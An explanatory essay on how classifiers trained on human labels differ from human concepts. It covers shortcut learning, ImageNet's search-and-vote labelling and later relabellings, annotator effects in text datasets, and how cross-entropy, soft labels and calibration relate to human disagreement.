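# What classifiers learn from human labels, and how it differs from human concepts

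## The claim that a classifier learns what people would say

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of categories. Classifiers sort phone pictures by subject, look for disease in medical scans and filter spam out of incoming mail. Most learn from labeled examples. A label is the category that a person gave an example or approved for it, and training adjusts the classifier to match the labels more often. This is why people often describe a trained classifier as having learned what a person would say.

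The claim is roughly right as a description of the classifier's answers, but it is much bolder as a description of how the classifier reaches them. Someone who calls a picture a cat can point to the whiskers and the ears. The classifier may use something else in the picture, possibly something that nobody has a word for. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) presents the question as a choice between grasping the concept of a cat and matching local patterns such as fur texture, colour and ear shape. These options overlap, since ear shape is also among the first things a person would mention.

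### How a network learns from labelled photographs

A computer can store a black-and-white photograph of a tabby, 50 pixels wide and 50 high, as a list of 2,500 numbers between 0 and 1, one for the grey of each pixel. Quanta Magazine's illustrated guide *How Can AI ID a Cat?* explains what a neural network does with such a list. The network is a large mathematical function made up of small ones, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with one more number (the bias), and outputs a number that is usually close to 0 or 1. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer is a single neuron whose output is, for example, near 1 for "cat" and near 0 for "not a cat". Each layer before it turns the photograph into a new list of numbers, which is an internal representation of the photograph.

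The weights and biases start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. A training algorithm then feeds in a photograph, compares the output with the label and, if they disagree, adjusts the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times through the whole collection. If we picture each photograph as a point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, the cat photographs occupy a complicated region, and training moves a boundary until it fits around that region. The network receives only the pixels and the labels, without any description of a cat.

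The network can pick up features from the pixels. A feature is a pattern in the input that a model or a person can use to decide the category. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature more exactly, as any function that takes an image and returns a number, such as how furry the image is. A feature is useful if, on average over the data, that number goes up and down with the label. The definition doesn't require that people be able to see the pattern.

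The phrase "over the data" also matters because it refers to the labelled distribution, which is the kind of inputs, in their usual proportions, from which the labelled examples came. If the photographs came from pet owners, for example, most would show a cat indoors, in decent light, facing the camera. A new picture from another pet owner would belong to that distribution, but a grainy infrared frame from a wildlife camera would not, even with a cat in the middle of it.

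### The argument in steps

With these terms the case for saying that a classifier learns what people would say is short.

1. People label the photographs, or approve labels that something else proposed.
2. Training changes the network so that its outputs match those labels as often as possible.
3. With enough examples, the match carries over to new photographs from the same labelled distribution.
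4. So, for a new photograph of that kind, the network's output is a good prediction of what a labeller would have answered.

The first step implies that a set of labelled images is a large record of human behaviour. Princeton University's *To See Like a Human* describes how the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths found a collection of images of birds and planes that people had sorted for training machines. He estimated that it held more data on how people use categories than cognitive psychology had produced in its whole history. The second step is true by construction, although what counts as a good match depends on the mathematical objective the designers choose.

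The third step is the one that could fail, because a big enough network can match its training labels without having learned anything about cats. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosophical review of what networks learn, Freiesleben (2023) notes that networks can fit even random noise perfectly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) remark in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that if the aim were only to reproduce the labels on a fixed set of pictures, "a lookup table would do just as well". Researchers therefore set aside some of the labelled photographs at random before training and test the network on those. Freiesleben finds that the standard theorems of learning theory don't guarantee that a network will pass, but that the practical record is strong enough to conclude that networks come close to the best possible predictor in many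 settings where the kind of data doesn't change. That seems a fair reading, so the third step is supported much more by experience than by theory.

More precisely, a classifier learns to predict which label a person would choose from a fixed list, and that list may not include what the person would naturally say. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) gives the example of the ImageNet challenge, whose 1,000 categories were used to train many well-known classifiers. The categories include more than a hundred types of dog but no category "dog". Most people shown an unfamiliar dog would just say "dog". A classifier with this list has to name a breed, and an answer like "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" suggests far more knowledge than the model has.

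Mueller also concludes that any resemblance to human categories is "as likely as not smuggled in" with the training set and has little to do with the algorithm. A classifier will tend to respond in line with human categories because people made the ones it was trained on, but engineers could as easily train it on categories that no person would form.

### The same answer and the same reasons

The four steps above support the claim that, within the labelled distribution, the model gives the answer people would give. They do not address whether it gives that answer for the reasons people would, although people often confuse the two claims.

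Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, describes the gap using the distinction between a concept's extension and its meaning, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The extension is the collection of things that fall under the concept. The meaning includes what follows from the concept, for example that a cat is an animal, has four legs and a head, and usually has fur. People who label photographs use the meaning, but they provide only part of the extension, sorted into cats and other things. Many meanings fit the same examples. If every basketball in a collection is orange and nothing else is, the examples alone do not determine whether they stand for "basketball" or "orange".

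The usual example of what human reasons would look like is a slide about a cat from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides for an August 2016 briefing to prospective bidders on the agency's explainable AI programme, describes the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions and needs to understand the rationale for them. The cat slide is in a later progress update with the same title (Gunning, 2017). Under "Today", the system returns "This is a cat (p = .93)" and the user is left wondering why. Under "Tomorrow", it also gives reasons. The animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and "it has this feature", with a small image in place of a word.

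If asked, a person would mention fur, whiskers and claws. Including the image makes sense, because people also recognise things by sight that they would struggle to describe. But the slide sets out a goal, and gives no evidence that the network that output only ".93" had used fur or whiskers. A system could print the longer answer even if it had reached its classification in some other way.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that a classifier can give the same answers as people for a different reason. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned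 to go by location. At least three rules would have worked on the original layout, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would go by shape, but high accuracy on pictures with that layout is consistent with any of the three. The experiment proves only that this can happen, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, a type designed for images, could not have learned this location rule.

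"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" traces the temptation to overlook such cases to the "same strategy assumption", the tacit belief that human-like performance implies a human-like method. This assumption misled people about animals first. Rats in one laboratory seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, even though rats have poor colour vision, but they were actually using the smell of the paint.

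The problem persists in newer models. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested six vision models on photographs of objects that look like faces. In their opening example, three models answer "Human" when asked what kind of face a region of the photograph shows. Two of the three still answer "Human" after the region is cut into tiles and shuffled until no face remains, and one of them, Qwen2-VL, does so even when the region is a single flat colour. This is partly because the question presupposes a face, and a different question about the same patch gets a different answer. But a flat patch of colour has no eyes or mouth, so the answer "Human" cannot have come from their arrangement, which is the reason a person would give.

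### Four kinds of feature

A classifier may rely on different features from the ones people use. Freiesleben distinguishes four kinds of feature it might use, illustrating them with the task of telling sweaters from shoes. The same distinctions apply to telling cats from dogs.

| Kind of feature | Sweaters and shoes (Freiesleben) | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | the shape of the object | the build of the whole animal |
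| Likely cues that people use | pleats, shoelaces | whiskers, pointed ears, slit pupils |
| Likely cues that people do not use | the fine texture typical of a sweater | small-scale regularities in how a cat's coat varies from pixel to pixel |
| Spurious features | colours, fabrics or backgrounds peculiar to the dataset | a sofa, if the collection has cats indoors and dogs on grass |

The row of defining features is hard to apply to cats. Mueller observes that the properties of human categories are mostly characteristic and allow exceptions, and some cats are hairless or tailless. They are cats because of their descent, which a photograph can't show. Body shape is about the closest an image can get to a defining feature, and it overlaps with the cues that people use. This overlap matters little for the question of reasons, because a person would accept either as a reason for a classifier's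 label.

Some cues are reliable even though people ignore them and have no name for them, which makes them easy to mistake for errors. A regularity in cat fur, for example, is present wherever the cat is. Freiesleben suggests that people ignore the texture of sweaters because other features predict better and are easier to see from a distance. A network doesn't share the history that gave people this preference. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature", and they report highly predictive patterns in standard image collections that people cannot perceive. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends this finding to medical images.

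The sofa, by contrast, predicts "cat" only because of how somebody put the collection together, and the classifier may label a cat photographed in a meadow as a dog. A feature that predicts the label in the labelled data but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut. The line between shortcuts and reliable cues is blurred in practice, because the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe are brittle. A tiny, deliberate change to the pixels can make them indicate the wrong category. They still predict the label in ordinary, unaltered photographs, however, whereas the sofa may not.

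A classifier could use any of the four and still give the same answer as people on photographs like those it trained on. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well use all of them. He speculates that, for pure prediction, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

### The belief that a network must have formed human concepts

Many people in machine learning would resist the idea that reasons are so open. Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively, such as "whisker". This definition is broad, and what it covers can change. A pattern in fur that no one has noticed would become a human concept once a researcher learned to spot it and explained it to a colleague. As Freiesleben reconstructs it, the common belief is that networks must have developed the same concepts as people, because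 networks now do tasks that only people could do before and people rely on concepts for these tasks. The belief also holds that these concepts are located somewhere in the network, in its weights, its layers or even its single neurons.

Räz gives the standard textbook account, in which the first layers of an animal classifier detect colours and simple textures, the middle layers combine these into ears, eyes and fur, and the last layer combines those into animals. Gunning's 2017 slides include a similar diagram, in which neurons in the last layer respond to "highly complex, abstract concepts". Fred Kennedy, who directed the Tactical Technology Office at the same agency, DARPA, told a conference panel that the features networks pick out "have very little to do with how humans identify things" (C4ISRNET, 2018). The diagram and the remark are weak evidence about what networks learn, but they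 show that the people funding the research had not settled the question.

Networks clearly classify pictures well, and few would deny that people use concepts when they sort pictures. It is less clear that a network must learn the same concepts to succeed. Two arguments give this claim some support. Räz points out that cats and dogs both have fur, heads, paws and eyes, so a network that has to recognise both animals could gain by learning to detect each of these features once and using it for both. Engineers also routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which Freiesleben argues would not work if the network had learned only spurious features. But the useful features could just as well be reliable cues that people do not use as familiar ones such as whiskers. If networks needed human concepts to perform well, more capable models should also have features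 that people find easier to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which compares about 6,000 features from six vision models with different training objectives, rejects that link in its title, although one strong model, DINOv3, was more interpretable than the overall pattern would suggest.

So a network's accuracy on cats does not show whether it has formed the concept "whisker". Whether it has, and where the concept is located, are separate questions of fact about that network. Freiesleben judges the evidence mixed on whether networks learn human concepts and weak on whether single neurons hold them. He would say that part of a network represents a concept only if the part becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering the part removes or changes what the concept contributes to the answer. A neuron that becomes active for whiskers meets only the first condition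 if the network recognises cats just as well without it.

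## How human judgements become training labels

People can label photographs themselves or only approve labels that something else proposed. ImageNet used the second method. Search engines returned photographs for each category name, and paid workers then voted on whether the name fitted each photograph.

### From search query to label

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the organisers' account of the annual contest built on the ImageNet collection. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) adds details of the voting.

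1. The organisers picked 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy. No category on the list may contain another, which is why it has breeds such as "whippet" but no "dog".
2. For each category they sent the name and its synonyms to several search engines, in several languages, and sometimes added the parent category ("whippet dog").
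3. Every photograph that came back took the category behind the search as its proposed label.
4. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a description of one category, links to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate photographs. They selected every photograph that contained an object of that category, under instructions to ignore whatever else was in the picture.
5. Several workers saw each grid, and a photograph entered the collection if a large enough majority had selected it.

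The vote removed many wrong labels. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) puts the accuracy of image search engines at only about 10%. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) used Flickr searches for 100 of the categories without a vote, and between 10% and 50% of the resulting labels were right, depending on the category. But workers could only accept or reject the one label proposed for an image. They could not suggest a better one, and they did not know what the other 999 categories were.

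A photograph in ImageNet shows a man in an old German army uniform and a spiked helmet. Its label is "pickelhaube", the name of the helmet, because that was what the search was for. A worker whose grid of images was headed "pickelhaube" would look for the helmet, find it and select the photograph. Other answers would also be right. Most people asked what the photograph shows would say "a soldier", and many would pick "military uniform" if they had to choose from ImageNet's list.

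Similar categories cause a different problem. The list has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert looking through a grid of images for one breed will probably accept some of the others. If the search engine returned an image of the wrong breed, the vote is unlikely to remove it.

### Asking a different question about the same photographs

Tsipras and colleagues measured how much labels depend on the question annotators are asked. They took 10,000 photographs, ten per category, from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled photographs on which researchers usually measure accuracy. ImageNet's organisers had collected the validation photographs in the same way as the training photographs. Since nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, the team shortlisted about 14 labels for each photograph, using its existing label and the top five predictions from each of ten models. Annotators first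 answered the original yes-or-no question for every label on the shortlist. New annotators then took the labels with the most support, usually fewer than five, chose one for each object and said which object was the main one.

When asked the yes-or-no question, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's for nearly 40% of the photographs. Even where they saw a single object, they often accepted several categories for it, sometimes as many as ten. A second group, who had to choose among the candidates side by side, selected far fewer. This group had no more expertise than the first, so lack of expertise can't fully explain why the first group accepted so many labels.

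Having to choose between labels also changed which one people picked. Annotators found objects from more than one category in 2,156 of the photographs, and in 650 of these most annotators named a main object other than the one on the label. Over the whole sample, their main label matched ImageNet's only about 80% of the time, although ImageNet's label was among the options. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to measuring how much the labels differ from what a person would say, but it is a rough measure. It may overstate the difference because some of the mismatches are dog breeds that the annotators could not tell apart, where the original label may well be right. It may also understate the difference because the shortlist steered people towards ImageNet's vocabulary, and nobody could answer "soldier".

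### Whether classifiers pick up the procedure's habits

If the label depends partly on the search, a classifier can raise its score by learning to guess the search. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had happened. They relabelled the validation set, again with models proposing candidate labels. They kept the original label where every model agreed with it, which left 24,889 photographs for people to judge. Five raters looked at each photograph with up to eight candidates at once and answered yes, no or maybe to each. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. No label survived for the other 3,163.

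Beyer and colleagues compared real models with a hypothetical classifier that picks at random from all the valid labels for a photograph. Of the photographs labelled "desktop computer", 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, so this classifier would match the original label only 29.9% of the time. Two of the strongest real models matched it 71.1% of the time. The best models also did better than the random picker across 253 categories with this kind of ambiguity, and the researchers conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labelling.

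That conclusion is a little hasty. A person asked for the main object would not pick at random either, and a search for "desktop computer" presumably tends to return photographs with the computer in the middle. A model that named the most prominent object would therefore do better than picking at random, even if it had learned nothing about searches.

The 650 photographs in which Tsipras and colleagues' annotators chose a different main object from the labelled one are a better test, because the labelled object isn't the most prominent. Models still gave the ImageNet label much more often than if they had chosen randomly among the objects. They may do this by learning which objects tend to appear together under each label. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often contain a military uniform, but those labelled "military uniform" seldom contain a pickelhaube, so a model that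 detects both is more likely to be correct if it answers "pickelhaube". Such a rule would be a shortcut, since it depends on how the photographs were collected.

Models could not learn to tell two labels apart when the searches returned the same kind of photographs for both. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the photographs labelled "sunglass" and "sunglasses" show the same thing. For some of the pairs that annotators confuse, Tsipras and colleagues found that no model did much better than chance.

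### The 2026 relabelling

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, the most thorough audit so far. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation photographs. They worked on related categories together, studied the photographs before settling on a definition for each category, and drew a box around every immediately noticeable object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the categories. They also found that 33.3% of all photographs had more than one valid label.

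Some of the errors are obvious, such as the suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others took research. The team traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah to confirm that the snake was an American sidewinder. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" does contain a mouse, but also a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt and three other things on the list.

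ReImageNet's labels also depend on how they were collected. The annotators began by labelling every object they could find, but gave this up because the result depended on how hard each of them looked. In earlier relabelling projects, which used different instructions, the share of photographs with several labels ranged from 11% to 21.6%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with Beyer and colleagues' labels, leaving out doubtful cases. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of photographs according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to Beyer and colleagues' labels. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of photographs. It seems safe to say that between one in nine and one in six of the original labels is wrong, though it is less settled which ones.

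### Why corrected labels help some models more than others

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the old labels and the new. Supervised models, which learned the categories from ImageNet's own labels, scored 0.05 to 1.2 percentage points higher on the new labels. Models that learned from photographs with captions gained 2 to 3 points. Multimodal language models (chatbots that accept pictures as well as text) gained 5 to 6 points. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 72.5% to 77.6%.

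These numbers have at least four possible explanations. The most obvious is that the supervised models had learned the procedure's patterns, including its mistakes, and so lost about as much from the corrections as they gained.

The supervised models started higher, so they had less room to rise. The change in scoring also affected them less. Under the new labels any valid answer counts, so a model that predicts "desk" where the old label was "computer mouse" now gets credit, even though the old label was not wrong. The annotators could also see suggestions from other models as they worked, which may have shifted the new labels towards the predictions of similar models.

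An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), helps separate some of this. The group relabelled 31,250 of the photographs, covering 625 categories. For 2,972 of these photographs, the annotators rejected the original label and found another that fitted. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published scores, show four of the models' answers for those photographs.

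| Model | Where it gets the categories | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, new labels | Repeats the rejected label | Gives a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | training on ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | 61% | 28% |
| DINOv3 with nearest neighbours | labels of the most similar ImageNet training photographs | 84.2% | 85.6% | 54% | 28% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | training on captioned photographs | 84.1% | 87.1% | 48% | 34% |
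| GPT-4o | general training on text and images | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38% | 38% |

DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 start at the same level, so they have the same room to improve, but the model that looks up ImageNet's labels gains half as much as the other.

Lenient scoring matters more. On the photographs whose label the annotators replaced, GPT-4o lost as many points as it gained. Its whole gain of 6 points comes from photographs where the old label was one of several valid ones, and from photographs with no valid label, which Kisel and colleagues counted as correct for every model. EVA-02 gained about 3 points from the same leniency but lost about 3 by giving old labels that the annotators had rejected. So roughly half of the 6-point difference between the two models' gains comes from the scoring, and half from EVA-02 repeating rejected labels. EVA-02 had less to gain from lenient scoring because it already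 named the object that the search had been for. It could have learned to do this as a habit, in which case habit also explains some of the scoring half, or it could just be better at recognising objects.

The influence of the suggestions is harder to determine. When Kisel and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4o's answers on the disputed photographs, without saying where they came from, the annotators revised many labels, and GPT-4o's accuracy on those photographs rose from 34% to 55%. The annotators may have changed their labels because GPT-4o was right or because its answers were persuasive. ReImageNet's final round of checking also uses such suggestions, so they could account for some of the 5 to 6 points.

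Kisel and colleagues also report a small test that avoids the scoring problem. An expert had relabelled photographs from four categories in the weasel family, and the test used the 159 that ended up with one label each, so no model could benefit from lenient scoring. EVA-02 led SigLIP 2 by 73.6% to 67.9% on the old labels but trailed it by 80.5% to 91.8% on the expert's. GPT-4o, which had been last of the three on the old labels, also overtook EVA-02. The old labels were unusually bad in these categories. Almost every photograph labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, showed a pet ferret. Four categories picked for their errors can't support a general conclusion, but the reversal is what one would expect if EVA-02, the supervised model, had learned the old labels' quirks.

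Volkov and colleagues tried something similar on a larger scale by cutting out 38,628 regions with exactly one labelled object in each. EVA-02 scored higher than SigLIP 2 on whole photographs but one point lower on these crops. However, cropping also removes scenery and changes the size of objects, which may hurt a model trained on whole photographs for reasons unrelated to labels.

On balance, a weaker form of the inference holds. Supervised models did learn some of the procedure's biases, but comparing 1.2 points with 5 to 6 makes the effect look about twice as large as it is. These models also don't copy every mistake. Guo found that 61% of the photographs that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers get "wrong" have a wrong label.

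### Layouts and authors in text data

Text makes it easier to deliberately vary how a question is asked. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, but each person was randomly assigned one of five screen layouts. Annotators who saw both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language marked 33.5%. Rates of offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the five layouts.

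The team trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout, starting from BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The classifiers' predictions differed too. For hate speech, agreement between classifiers trained on different layouts ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though labels from any two groups of annotators would probably produce some difference. But a classifier did no better on test labels from its own layout than on labels from another. The layout changed the labels, but not in a way that the classifiers could use to improve their predictions, perhaps because ordinary disagreement among annotators obscured the pattern.

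Individual annotators can affect a dataset much more strongly. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets for which crowd workers wrote the examples, with a few workers writing most of them. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA consist of multiple-choice questions, the first about science and the second about everyday knowledge. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

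Adding the writer's identity to each example raised BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on MNLI and CommonsenseQA were under 2 points, and the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. BERT could also learn to recognise the most prolific writers from their text alone, with good results on CommonsenseQA and poor results on MNLI.

The team then tested BERT on examples by authors whose work it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size, for all five groups of new authors. Results on the other two collections were mixed, with drops of up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI. New authors might write harder questions, so Geva and colleagues also tried moving between 10% and 30% of a prolific author's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that author's questions rose by 10 to 20 points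 in the two multiple-choice collections, which would not happen if the questions were just hard. For MNLI it barely changed. MNLI has about 400,000 examples by 380 authors, against 5,457 by 84 in OpenBookQA, and its most prolific authors wrote a smaller share of the examples.

So classifiers partly learn to model the annotator, at least in small collections where a few authors wrote most of the examples. This finding does not carry over directly to ImageNet, because its workers did not make the images they labelled. The nearest thing to an author there is the search engine, since its results determined which pictures would represent each category.

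### A more exact version of the claim

A classifier learns to predict the output of a labelling procedure, for inputs of the kind that the procedure collected. In ImageNet, a photograph's label is the category whose search returned it, provided that enough workers agreed the object was there. No one chose the label from a fixed list, so it is inaccurate to say that an ImageNet classifier predicts which label a person would choose from one.

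For a clear photograph of one familiar object, the label may differ from what a person would say unprompted only in being more specific. For a cluttered desk, a terrier or a man in a spiked helmet, the label and the unprompted answer can fail to match even when nobody has made a mistake. A classifier that gives the label in such a case has correctly predicted the result of the labelling procedure but not what the person would say.

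## What the training objective rewards

A labelling procedure assigns each photograph a category. The training objective, or loss, measures the mismatch between that category and the network's output, and training reduces it. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, for which the best possible output is a prediction of how often each label would come up for that input.

### Cross-entropy loss and a photograph that divides people

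A classifier usually gives each category a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss on one labelled photograph is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the classifier gave the recorded label and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when *q* is 1 and grows without limit as *q* approaches 0.

Suppose 7 out of 10 people would call a photograph a cat and 3 would call it a fox, and the dataset records one randomly chosen person's answer. The expected loss is then 0.7 times the loss for the label "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for the label "fox".

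| Probability given to "cat" | Loss if the label is "cat" | Loss if the label is "fox" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Raising the probability of "cat" from 70% to 90% lowers the loss by 0.25 when the label is "cat" but raises it by 1.10 when the label is "fox". Because 30% of the labels are "fox", the expected loss rises. If the network gives "cat" the probability *q*, the expected loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the expected loss is lowest.

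The same holds for any number of categories. If people choose category *c* with probability *p*(*c*) and the network gives it *q*(*c*), the expected loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy, the sum of −*p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), which measures how divided people are. The network can't change it. The second is the sum of *p*(*c*) ln(*p*(*c*)/*q*(*c*)), which is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every category. So the loss is lowest when the network gives each label its conditional probability given the input.

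A loss that only counts errors is lowest when the classifier always gives the majority label. If 70% of people label a kind of photograph "cat" and 30% label it "fox", always answering "cat" is wrong 30% of the time. Answering "fox" for a random 30% of these photographs, to mirror the human split, is wrong 42% of the time. The best answer is the same whether people divide 70 to 30 or 99 to 1. Researchers rarely train networks on this loss directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. But accuracy, the usual test score, counts errors the same way, so it also favors always giving the majority label.

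The figure of 70% also depends on the dataset recording one random person's answer. If five people vote and the dataset keeps only the winner, this photograph gets the label "cat" about 84% of the time, so 84% becomes the best output. With more voters, it approaches 100%. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that majority labels are an ideal training target only for images on which everyone agrees. Cross-entropy rewards matching the spread of the recorded labels, which may be much narrower than the spread of opinion. It also rewards repeating any mistake that labellers tend to share.

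### What the result leaves open

All of this describes the best possible predictor, and as Freiesleben points out, no standard theorem guarantees that training will find it. If the divisive photograph appears once in the collection, with the label "cat", a network can reduce its loss on that photograph to almost zero by memorising the label. It will predict something like 70% only if it treats the photograph much like others whose labels vary.

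The result also determines a predictor's output only for inputs that could appear in the labelled data. If infrared frames from a wildlife camera could not appear there, two predictors can both have the lowest possible loss and still give opposite answers for the same frame.

The training objective doesn't constrain how the network computes its answer, so the network could use the shape of an animal's muzzle or the texture of its coat. The labels don't record people's reasons either. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had people judge a statement against a written caption and later against the photograph that the caption described, explaining their answer each time. They compared 850 pairs of answers, all for statements where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason.

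### Soft labels and CIFAR-10H

Joshua Peterson told Princeton University that a perfect model "should be confused, because the world is confusing, intrinsically". To test whether ordinary classifiers are confused in the way people are, his team needed soft labels, which record how labellers divided over an example, such as 70% cat and 30% fox, instead of assigning it a single category.

The CIFAR-10H dataset records how people classified the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, each only 32 pixels wide and high, in ten categories such as cat, deer and ship. The small size was useful because people disagree about such pictures more often than about sharp ones. For the study, 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 pictures by clicking one of the ten category names, whose positions varied. The dataset contains 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. Most of the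 disagreement fell on about 30% of the images.

The team first trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with one ordinary label each. They then trained copies of each network further on 9,000 of the test images, using different kinds of label, and measured the cross-entropy between the networks' outputs and the human answers for the other 1,000. They did this ten times, so that each of the 10,000 test images was held out once. The results for two of the networks are below. Lower scores are better, but even a perfect forecast would score above 0 because the score includes the entropy of the human answers.

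| Labels in the second round of training | VGG | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary labels | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| One average soft label for each category | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| A soft label for each image | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| One human answer for each image, drawn afresh on every pass | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Networks trained only on ordinary labels did not reproduce the spread of human labels well, and soft labels closed much of the gap without reducing accuracy. Roughly 60% of the improvement over ordinary labels came from category averages, which show that people sometimes mistake cats for dogs but not which cats. The rest required information about which individual pictures people disagree on.

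The last row of the table fits the mathematics best. These networks were trained on one person's answer at a time, and they matched the spread of human answers about as well as the networks trained on soft labels. So a dataset of single labels can still reflect disagreement, provided each label is one person's answer and not the result of a vote. However, training could use up to 150 separate answers for each image, one on each pass through the data, and few real datasets have nearly that many.

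### Disagreement about sentences

Blurry pictures are a fairly simple source of disagreement, but people also disagree about sentences they can read perfectly well. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgements for each of 4,645 items. Most of the items came from MNLI and from SNLI, a similar collection with the same three answers (follows, contradicts or neither). From these two collections, they took only items on which three of the five original annotators had agreed. In one item, the text describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people answered that the statement follows from the text, and fifty answered neither.

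Carelessness is unlikely to explain much of this disagreement. Annotators had to pass a test, and Nie and colleagues blocked those who did badly on easy items hidden among the real ones. They also gave a sample of the items to a second group of 100 people, whose answers divided in almost the same proportions. On a scale from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap, the two groups differed by 0.04 to 0.07.

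No model came close to that. The best distance in any of the three collections was about 0.21, and on the MNLI items all nine models scored between 0.31 and 0.32, slightly worse than assigning every answer equal probability (0.30). More accurate models did not reliably match the spread better. Nie and colleagues did not find the gap very surprising, since nobody had designed these models to capture a range of opinion, and choosing items with narrow majorities made the test harder than usual. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that a trained classifier's probabilities show how people would divide.

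### Why calibration can mislead

Researchers often check a classifier's probabilities by measuring its calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

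Calibration error is a poor measure of how well a classifier reflects human disagreement if "correct" means agreeing with the majority. Suppose people divide 70 to 30 in favour of "cat" on each of 100 photographs, and a classifier gives "cat" 70% each time. Its top answer always agrees with the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, its confidence is 70% and its calibration error is 0.30. A classifier that gives "cat" 100% each time has a calibration error of zero, though its output shows none of the disagreement.

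In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed this with real data. On the SNLI part of Nie and colleagues' dataset, they scored an imaginary classifier that reports the exact human proportions for every item. Its calibration error was 0.25, against 0.14 for RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, but the average share of its probability that would have to move to match the human proportions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

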